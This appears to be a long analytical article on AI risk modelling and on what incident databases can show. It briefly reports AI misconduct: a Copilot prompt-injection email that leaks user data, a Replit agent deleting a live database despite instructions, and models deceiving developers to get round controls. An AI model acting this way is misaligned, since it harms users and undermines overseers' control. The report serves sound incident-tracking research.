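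Incident data can reveal missing scenarios if record keepers accept events that fit no existing category. The data can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. If 10 of 200 recorded incidents are each the only one of their kind, a standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 10 in 200, or 5%. This estimate assumes that incidents keep arising in the same way, and it doesn't measure how bad the new kind will be. That limitation may not matter much for fraud, where most losses probably come from familiar schemes, but an unlisted scenario matters far more when a single event could cause more harm than all the others combined.

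Numerical estimates can also attract misplaced trust. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that term. More data can narrow an estimate but can't ensure that people interpret it correctly. It could even make the problem worse if a well-documented phishing rate makes people trust a guess about power stations elsewhere in the same model.

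### The replies

Defenders of risk models answer that people who refuse to estimate a risk still act as if they had. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the chance of a $100 million loss. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the loss is above 2%. A company that declines is acting as if the chance were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That claim also needs evidence about whether restrictions raise or lower a risk that they consider too uncertain to quantify.

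The reply is right that nobody can avoid judging the risk, but that doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across the whole range of estimates, including a negligible risk. Where such policies are enough, the exact figure hardly matters. People would still have to argue about probabilities when considering burdensome measures that make sense only if the risk is high.

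Another reply is that a model can rank safeguards correctly even when its total is wrong. The fictitious phishing network shows when that holds. Suppose the company can afford either a filter that lets through half as many AI-written messages or training that cuts the chance of compromise by a quarter for every message in the inbox. In the original network, the filter prevents 600 compromises per 100,000 messages and the training prevents 420. If the true number of messages is ten times higher, both figures grow tenfold and the filter still prevents more. But in the rival network, where authorship makes no difference, the filter prevents only 336 compromises and the training still prevents 420. So a ranking can stay correct despite an error that affects every option equally, but an error about what causes what can change it.

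Coarse bands allow numerical estimates with less precision. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method used by nuclear and aerospace engineers, to work without a history of failures. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that trace a path to harm and record their evidence and assumptions. They give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The top likelihood band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything less likely than about one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

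The method favours breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. It also leans towards caution, using the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. A system's headline figure is the highest risk level of any scenario, not a sum, so a system with twenty dangerous scenarios can get the same figure as a system with one, although a separate matrix shows how many there are. A spreadsheet version of the method was in initial user testing at the time of publication.

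Bands make false precision harder, but they don't remove disagreement about the risk. On a scale with one band for each factor of ten, the median estimates of the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters would still fall in different bands. Uncertainty also grows along a chain of steps. If three steps each have a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand, a range that covers three bands. An assessor has to use judgement to pick one of them, because the inputs don't determine which is right.

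### From fraud to catastrophe

None of the four objections is a good reason for an insurer not to estimate losses to AI-written phishing, because there are plenty of cases and the insurer can check its estimate against next year's claims. At the other extreme, the stakes can be so large that they outweigh any doubt about the probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance still means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however small the chance that God exists. The expected death toll is a poor basis for drastic policy until somebody can justify choosing one of those percentages over the other.

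Many of the harms that AI risk modellers study involve both common and rare events. An attack that shuts down a region's power might begin with a stolen password, which is common, and end with the failure of safety systems, which is rare. Incident data can support the probabilities of the early steps in such a model, but those of the last steps remain guesses. A modeller who publishes only the product of these probabilities hides how much the estimate depends on guesses.

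## Whether one classification of threats can serve everyone

Incident records can support the early steps of a risk model only if the people who keep the records and those who build the model classify events the same way. They have many schemes to choose from, as MIT researchers have counted at least 74 frameworks for AI risk (cited in Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*).

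### What has to be shared

Two teams that want to pool their records need the same names for attackers, targets and the steps in between. They also have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to measure harm, and whether a failure that happens five times is one incident or five.

Organizations that share a classification of threats don't need the same risk model. The fictitious company's original phishing network and its rival had the same variables with the same names, but gave different answers on whether AI-written messages are more dangerous. Because the names matched, one log that recorded authorship could show which network was right.

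Golpayegani and colleagues built a vocabulary that works this way. One part defines general concepts for describing an AI system's use and risks, and another lists examples from the EU AI Act and international standards. They then merged both parts into a larger vocabulary that a community group at W3C, the web standards body, maintains by consensus. Software can read and search this larger vocabulary. Two companies can also use it to describe a risk in the same terms, even if they disagree about how likely the risk is.

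The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised saw having several risk models as an advantage. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, we can be more confident in them, and if they diverge, we learn which assumptions matter. But when teams choose different structures for the same scenario, their results are hard to compare. Common building blocks, such as a standard set of attacker steps, would make comparison easier.

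### Where an incident begins

In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything in it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, recorded this as a demonstration rather than realised harm because nobody had documented any harm to a customer.

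Whether it was an "incident" depends on whom you ask. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions:

| Definition | What qualifies | Must harm have occurred? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | No |
| AIAAIC, a public repository | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | No |
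| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, to which AI led directly or indirectly | Yes |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Similar harms, mostly with a higher bar, such as death or "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure | Yes |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of event involving the most advanced AI models, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Not always |

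The Copilot demonstration might qualify for the AI Incident Database as a near harm. In the OECD's incident monitor, it would count as a hazard, which means an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. It would not meet the EU definition.

SB 53 has an exception that matters for risk models of lost control. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition, so the two states will at least collect reports of the same kind of precursor.

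Laws also set different thresholds for severe harm. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. An accident that killed 60 people and injured nobody else would exceed the casualty threshold in SB 53 but not the one in the RAISE Act. An analyst can apply either threshold if the incident record gives the number of deaths and injuries, but not if it only labels the accident "catastrophic".

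### Two counts of the same year

In an invented example, two teams read the same reports of AI-enabled fraud over one year. Both initially expect about 20 incidents a year. They express this as a Gamma distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, with a shape of 10 and a rate of 0.5 years. This is like having already seen 10 incidents in half a year. To update its estimate, each team adds its new incidents to the 10 and the year of observation to the 0.5, then divides the first total by the second.

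The first team includes near misses and counts 40 incidents. The second includes only events that caused harm and counts 25.

| | First team | Second team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents counted | 40 | 25 |
| New estimate per year | (10 + 40) / (0.5 + 1) = 33.3 | (10 + 25) / (0.5 + 1) = 23.3 |
| 95% range for the yearly rate | 24.7 to 43.2 | 16.3 to 31.7 |

The two teams agree on what happened, but they would judge a risk model that predicts 24 incidents a year differently. It passes easily with the second team but looks doubtful to the first, because 24 is just outside the first team's range.

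The teams could solve this without settling whether a near miss is an incident. It is safer to include near misses in pooled data and label them, because nobody can add them back if the second team has thrown them away. If the first team labels its 15 near misses, anyone can subtract them and get 23.3. The teams must also check which events the risk model was predicting, and whether their starting estimate of 20 included near misses.

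Duplicate entries can distort a count far more than near misses do. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. This is partly because the monitor groups news articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same death can be counted as a new incident.

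The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, but Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of the harms came from two entries, each about a large number of users or chatbots. The number of incidents in 2025 could therefore be 3, 12, 77 or over 100,000. To avoid this ambiguity, Mengesha and colleagues propose defining the question before counting, in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?"

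Kumar and colleagues wrote explicit rules for their registry and used them to merge 602 candidate records into 487. A campaign gets one record however many victims it has. If somebody discloses a vulnerability and criminals later exploit it, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of realised harm. The AI Incident Database instead files an event as a "variant" of an earlier incident when the two have similar causes, harms and systems, as *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains.

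Under the registry's rule, the 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude Code would be one record. That suits a risk model that predicts campaigns, but one that predicts break-ins also needs the number of organisations affected.

### Steps, causes and harms

MITRE ATT&CK sorts attacks on ordinary computer systems by how they unfold. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* that its companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with training data. OWASP, a software security organisation, publishes a top ten of risks for AI agents. Kumar and colleagues could assign at least one of its headings to 451 of their 487 records. The other 36 were outside its scope because it covers only software agents.

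Other schemes classify causes. MIT's causal taxonomy classifies events by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they came before or after deployment. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) records what the AI system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. For example, a face recognition system might use a neural network and fail because its training data left out some groups of people. Since news reports rarely explain the technical failure, coders can mark a label as "known" or "potential".

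Some schemes classify harms. Under the one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an AI harm must involve a harmed party, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The scheme separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the OECD's definition of an incident also serves as a short list of harms.

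Here is how an analyst might code the extortion campaign:

| Scheme | Possible coding | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATT&CK (steps) | Initial Access, Exfiltration and other tactics | Which steps AI carried out, and the size of the ransom demands |
| MIT causal (causes) | Human, intentional, after deployment | How the attack worked, and how much of it AI did |
| GMF (causes) | Goal: writing code. Method: language model. Failure: unclear | The criminal, and the steps of the attack |
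| CSET (harms) | Data theft from organisations, with possible financial loss, linked to Claude Code | The steps of the attack, and why the safeguards failed |

GMF fits awkwardly because Claude Code mostly worked as the criminal wanted, and its main failure was that it did not refuse. ATLAS hardly applies because AI was the attacker's tool rather than the target.

A Bayesian network of the campaign would need the steps from ATT&CK, the losses from CSET, and information on what the criminal could have done without AI, which none of the four schemes records. MIT's choice between human and AI comes closest, but it's too crude for a case like the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which people and AI shared the work.

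An incident without an attacker is even harder to fit into a list of attack steps. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. There is no attacker's move to record in ATT&CK, but MIT's causal taxonomy can code the incident as caused by an AI system, after deployment, and probably unintentionally. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that no attacker triggered. They compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. Finding this gap in the tests' coverage required sorting the tests and the incidents in the same way.

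Giving each incident only one label can also hide problems that need fixing. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each one a single main failure. In one case, an AI system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded this as a reliability failure, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response, which made an ordinary error dangerous. Their statistics count only the reliability failure, so anyone using them to decide what to fix could overlook the missing check.

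### How often coders agree

A shared scheme helps only if different people apply it the same way. Researchers measure this with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By Krippendorff's convention, a value above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

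Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between coders on 150 of their incidents, before the coders discussed their disagreements. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, and kappa was 0.58 for whether an incident had a plausible worst case. The coders had particular trouble deciding whether a use was malicious or merely improper, a distinction that a misuse model depends on.

The other human studies are very small. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labelled five AI security incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the share of the labels chosen by either of two coders that both chose. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third.

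*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a perfect kappa of 1.00 between its author and an engineer at Meta, and calls this strong evidence that the categories are unambiguous. But the two coded only 20 incidents. Coders who agree 86% of the time would still agree on all 20 about once in 20 tries, and with the study's rate of chance agreement, 86% would mean a kappa of about 0.82, which is good but not perfect.

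Automated coders vary widely in accuracy. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo matched human coding of 200 incidents 87% of the time for how organisations made amends and 79% for who was responsible. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. For two categories, 93% of the labels were right, but only 13% were right for weaknesses in vector databases, which AI systems use to look up information. On a separate, expert-curated set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, the method reproduced only 26% of the labels.

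Such errors can make a count too high or too low. Suppose the software puts 100 incidents in a category and 13 of them belong there. If those 13 are half of all the true cases, the total is 26 and the count is too high, but if they are a tenth, the total is 130 and the count is too low. Lambros and Wilson built a Bayesian model to make this correction and carry its uncertainty through to the result. For incidents drawn from news reports, they had no direct measurement of the share of true cases the software found in 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed it was about 1%. In the simple calculation above, that assumption multiplies the number of correct labels by about 100.

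They then compared the corrected ranking of risks with a vote by about 29 security practitioners. Kappa was about 0.20, and its uncertainty range included zero. Shared categories made the comparison possible, but we can't tell from labels this noisy whether the practitioners misjudged the risks or the incident ranking is wrong.

### The dangers without a catalogue

Cyberattacks are the easy case because they already have a shared classification, ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, for harmful manipulation, or for loss of control. Two teams that model AI-assisted biological attacks therefore each have to invent their own list of steps. If one team has "acquire the materials" as a single step and the other splits it into four, the teams can't compare their probabilities step by step.

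These catalogues would be harder to write than ATT&CK, which can draw on a long record of real intrusions. A detailed public list of the steps for making a biological weapon could also help someone make one, so parts of it might have to stay secret. Manipulation often has no clear beginning, and a victim may never notice it.

Loss of control may be the best place to start, because smaller failures are already on record. In the Replit deletion, an AI system acted against explicit instructions, which might also be a step in a larger disaster. The reports that SB 53 requires about deceptive models could document other such steps. But somebody would have to define the steps before these records could be combined into useful evidence.

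### Agreeing early or waiting

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Legal definitions determine who has to report what, so differences between them cause friction and someone eventually has to reconcile them. Several taxonomies, they argue, can be useful side by side because they answer different questions. The extortion campaign supports this, since no single scheme recorded both its steps and its harms.

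A drawback of having several schemes is that the labelling is left incomplete. The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes, and none of them has been applied to every incident. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Anyone using both schemes to link causes to harms therefore had at most 188 incidents to study. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes one set of fields for all databases, including causes, severity and separate types of harm.

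The argument for waiting is that categories go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) applied an existing taxonomy of remedies to thousands of incident reports, and 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%, needed subcategories that the taxonomy didn't have. Threats may change as fast as remedies. The law can change too. Golpayegani and colleagues had to work through seven versions of the EU AI Act while they built their vocabulary.

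A standard could also lock in a false assumption. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about the conditions for the six most studied attacks on AI systems. All six were relevant in practice, but researchers tended to assume the attacker had too much access. Studies of poisoning, for example, often assumed that an attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. If a standards body had adopted these threat models in full, companies would have prepared for an attacker they rarely face. The names of the attacks would not have caused this problem, so it seems sensible to agree on names early and leave assumptions about the attacker open.

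New categories can also be added without losing the ability to compare with older data. Jiao and colleagues largely kept the broad harm categories of earlier schemes and added types specific to children under them, such as sexualisation and compulsive use, so their counts can still be compared with others at the broad level. Kumar and colleagues give each record a permanent identifier that doesn't depend on its classification, so later analysts can reclassify old records. With these precautions, early agreement on definitions and counting rules carries little risk. Detailed categories are more likely to need changing, and teams can use different ones as long as somebody can translate between them.

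Researchers could test whether translation works well enough. The agreement studies so far can't settle this because each tests only one scheme at a time. A better experiment would give ten teams the same 300 incident reports. Five teams would use a common codebook. The other five would use their own categories, and an independent group would translate their results into the codebook's categories. Every team would then use its counts to update the same risk model and predict the next year's incidents.

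If the translated counts varied widely and led to worse predictions, that would be a strong argument for a single scheme. If they did about as well as the others, a single scheme would be unnecessary. And if the teams with the common codebook agreed with each other but all missed a kind of incident that the other teams found, the people who worry that a single scheme would lock in mistakes would be right.

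## What today's incident databases can and cannot show

Researchers can only categorize events that somebody has recorded. Most public records of AI incidents are in a handful of databases, and each collects events differently.

### How an event gets in

On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. The city posted a notice suspending the service, and within a week the AI Incident Database (AIID) had listed the crash as Incident 1825.

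Contributors send AIID news articles, and sometimes court filings, academic papers or social media posts, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what roughly 120 people read.

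The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify events. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. This method captures far more events than AIID does, including many that a risk modeller wouldn't want. In November 2026, the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. Another entry covered a police warning in Hyderabad. According to its summary, hackers using AI had caused significant financial fraud, yet the software labelled it a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

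AIAAIC's editors choose entries by hand and include controversies about algorithms and automation as well as incidents. The public can also submit events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its events from AIID and uses language models to reclassify them under five taxonomies and score the severity of harm in ten categories. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight such models with expert reviewers. Better labels would help, but they can't add events that AIID missed. Finding the same trend in AIID and the MIT tracker isn't independent confirmation, because both use the same records.

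The Agent Incident Registry has the strictest entry rules. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, and for each record they required a working link and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. They set aside 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a supporting source. The fixed edition has 487 records and runs to 5 September 2026.

AIID is growing quickly. It gained 466 IDs in the twelve months from August 2025, when an earlier roundup by Atherton began at 1153, to July 2026, which ended at 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It had gained another 210 by mid-November. At that point the OECD's monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, some 1,300 more than it showed in mid-September.

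These totals still mix events of very different sizes. The entry just before the Toyooka bus covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

### Why a rising count may not mean a rising rate

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. But people also used AI much more over those years, which would produce more incidents even if AI had become no more dangerous per use.

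Mengesha and colleagues had searched both databases for cases of chatbots giving bad answers to US users who seek support over suicide or self-harm, and they tried to separate the two effects for this harm. They took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that rate to all chatbots. They then used OpenAI's tests of successive models to estimate the share of unwanted answers at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

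| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor, with duplicates | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with an unwanted answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an unwanted answer | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

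On these estimates, the number of bad conversations grew by about 70%, while the chance that any one conversation went badly fell by almost half. The databases alone would make the problem appear to have grown six- to tenfold.

The estimates are rough. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it called challenging, so the totals are probably too high, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved as fast. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that harm per conversation fell while use grew and a 10% chance that both rose, and they treat the remaining 32% as too uncertain to classify. Even so, a sixfold rise in database entries is compatible with a fall in harm per conversation.

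Counts also depend on what the editors are interested in. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 come from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

The date of an entry can also be far from the date of the event. Among Incidents 1471 to 1592, 119 have a date, and 78 of those happened before May 2026, the earliest in 2020. Fourteen of the 119 are dated the first of a month, and chance would give about four, so some of these dates are probably placeholders. Some harms have no clear date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of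 fraud against families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations because the authorities took many of the children into care.

The OECD's monitor can create duplicate entries months after an event. In November 2026, its software labelled news of Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a health department website in June.

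The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That doesn't show a falling incident rate, because the share also falls when newspapers print more stories about new products. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses shares of coverage to compare 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. Shares are a reasonable way to study attention, but they can fall when the harm hasn't. If stories about AI fraud stay at 20 a week while stories about all AI harms rise from 100 to 200, fraud's share halves even if there is as much fraud as before.

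Changing a database's rules can also change its incident count. AIID keeps a separate list of "issues", or harms that nobody has yet observed, and its editors plan to align this list with the OECD's hazards. If they also merged it into the main list, the number of incidents would rise suddenly.

### A check against compulsory crash reports

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it and make a record. The record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through 80% of the harms that reached it, about 26% would get through all six. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral and pass every filter, while a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes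 in a country where few people speak English may never appear in any database.

Even companies that monitor their own systems miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where we can see how much the filters matter. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the total miles it drives once a year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with AIID's records, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025.

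AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.12 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could easily be chance. Each month of both series was also sorted by the same rules into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

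Part of the mismatch comes from scope. AIID's series includes Tesla crashes with a human supervising and a few incidents outside California, while the state's count includes collisions too small to make the news. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, although its dates span 74, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the two series agree so poorly that using news-based counts to track monthly changes in risk would be unwise.

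Abraham and colleagues used the mileage reports to calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate appeared to fall while the number of AIID incidents stayed roughly flat. They conclude that more driving, rather than worse driving, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but a decline like this would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate had no real trend.

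Abraham and colleagues propose a solution from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to act on incomplete case counts, so health agencies declared phases, such as acceleration or decline, without waiting for exact rates. The team wants expert panels to do the same for AI, with incident data as one of several inputs. To try this, they read AIID's reports on California and picked three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo, a robotaxi company, in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. These are sensible choices, but the team had already analysed the crash data, so it wasn't a blind test. The team also acknowledges that the turning points mark changes in how much the cars drove rather than how safely.

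Deepfake risk is harder to estimate because nobody is required to record deepfakes. To stand in for exposure, the team used the number of stars, or likes, that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw count of incidents surged. The finding held under many changes to the analysis settings. But every version relied on the same stars, which don't measure how many deepfakes people made with the tools.

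### What a risk model can take from the records

The table compares what a risk model needs with what the databases contain.

| What the model needs | What current records offer | What a modeller can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Almost nothing, apart from special cases such as California's mileage reports | Estimate a rate only with outside data on use |
| Date | Usually present, often approximate | Look for broad trends after removing duplicates |
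| System | AIID nearly always names the system and the organisation that deployed it | Group incidents by product |
| AI's contribution | Four categories in the Agent Incident Registry, and an optional label or plain text elsewhere | Separate an agent's own actions from human use of its output |
| Steps completed | Part of the story in some reports | Confirm that a path to harm is possible |
| Failed attempts | Mostly missing | Very little |
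| Size of loss | Present in some reports | Find a range, but not a reliable average |

AIID's basic fields are the most dependable, since Krawczyk and colleagues found them filled in for nearly all records, unlike the optional labels. The registry requires more detail, but Kumar and colleagues marked the AI system's role as debatable in 113 of its 487 records. None of the databases records what the attacker would have achieved without AI, so they can't be used to measure uplift.

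Failed attacks rarely become public, so success rates calculated from incident data can be far too high. The registry has 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks on AI agents in real use, and 92 of them (84%) caused harm. If another 1,000 attacks had failed without anyone disclosing them, the actual success rate would be about 8%.

The registry also contains 285 records of flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only five of those records involved real harm. The overall share of records with harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many such reports Kumar and colleagues happened to find. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from one website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

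Harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those for AI copilots that need human approval. Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the gap could also reflect where the records came from. Only two of the copilot records describe an attack or an accident in real use, compared with 33 for the fully autonomous systems. Most of the other copilot records came from researchers, who usually stop before anyone gets hurt.

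Reported losses are just as selective. The frauds that AIID added in mid-2026 include losses of about $2,000, $13,000, $14,000, £140,000 and nearly $1 million. A modeller can infer that a victim may lose $1 million, but the average of these figures is probably higher than the true average loss because newspapers rarely report a $50 loss. Kumar and colleagues had a field for the size of financial losses but left it out of their analysis because too few sources reported it.

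Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The lower bound holds if the entries describe real and relevant events, so an analyst would first have to remove the job forecasts from the OECD's monitor and decide what to do with the many AIID titles that contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

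For the fictitious phishing network, these databases could supply examples of AI-written messages and records of a few losses, but not the number of messages sent, the share that AI wrote, or the success rates of AI-written and other messages.

### Cybersecurity as the best case

Incident counts differ widely even in cybersecurity, where data should be plentiful because there are public lists of breaches and software flaws, as well as regular reports from security companies. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 11,497 incidents worldwide from October 2023 to March 2025, or about 640 a month, and a data set of 77,623 attack records from October 2022 to December 2023, or more than 5,000 a month. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the larger data set includes spam. The smaller one covers 257 "countries", although the world has only about 200, so it must count territories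 separately or contain errors.

Estimates of losses are no more reliable. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a forecast that cybercrime could cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, up from about $3 trillion in 2015. That would be nearly a tenth of the world's economic output, so the forecast either uses a very broad definition of cost or is much too high.

Established cybersecurity databases have biases too. Kumar and colleagues note that a public breach database comes with a warning that disclosure laws skew its contents. If hospitals have to disclose breaches and law firms don't, hospitals will appear to suffer more of them. Audits of the National Vulnerability Database, a US list of software flaws, have found inconsistencies that can change the conclusions researchers draw from it. A list of flaws also can't show how often attackers exploit them.

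These sources mostly omit AI's role, and the sources that specialise in AI are small. The AI Vulnerability Database has 40 vulnerabilities and ten visible reports, and it covers weaknesses in AI systems rather than attacks that use AI. Of the 148 incidents that AIID added in mid-2026, Atherton placed 11 in a group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. One is a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER, which a language model reportedly ran. In another, a support chatbot at Meta reportedly let attackers take over well-known Instagram accounts. These two incidents show that such attacks are possible, but not how many similar attempts failed.

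Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend in cyberattacks with their method. The method assumes that risk builds up through recorded use, but attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. The method also couldn't classify the trend in deepfake scams. The researchers could classify voice-cloning fraud only by measuring exposure across a broad population instead of among the people criminals had targeted.

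Ordinary breach data could still help estimate the baseline risk, but the totals are unlikely to reveal AI's effect while it is small. Suppose that attackers use AI in 5% of attacks and that it doubles their success rate. The total number of successful attacks would rise by only 5%. An analyst might detect that rise in a single data series recorded under constant rules if nothing else changed, but attackers and defences change all the time.

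### What the databases are good for

People who keep these databases can answer that they never set out to measure rates. The stated aim of the AI Incident Database (AIID) is to learn from experience, as similar databases do in aviation and computer security. An August 2026 post on its blog argued that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent a repeat. NASA has long collected voluntary reports about aviation safety, and states that they can't show how often a problem occurs or whether it is getting worse. But if a pilot reports a confusing runway sign, the airport can fix it without knowing how many other pilots misread it.

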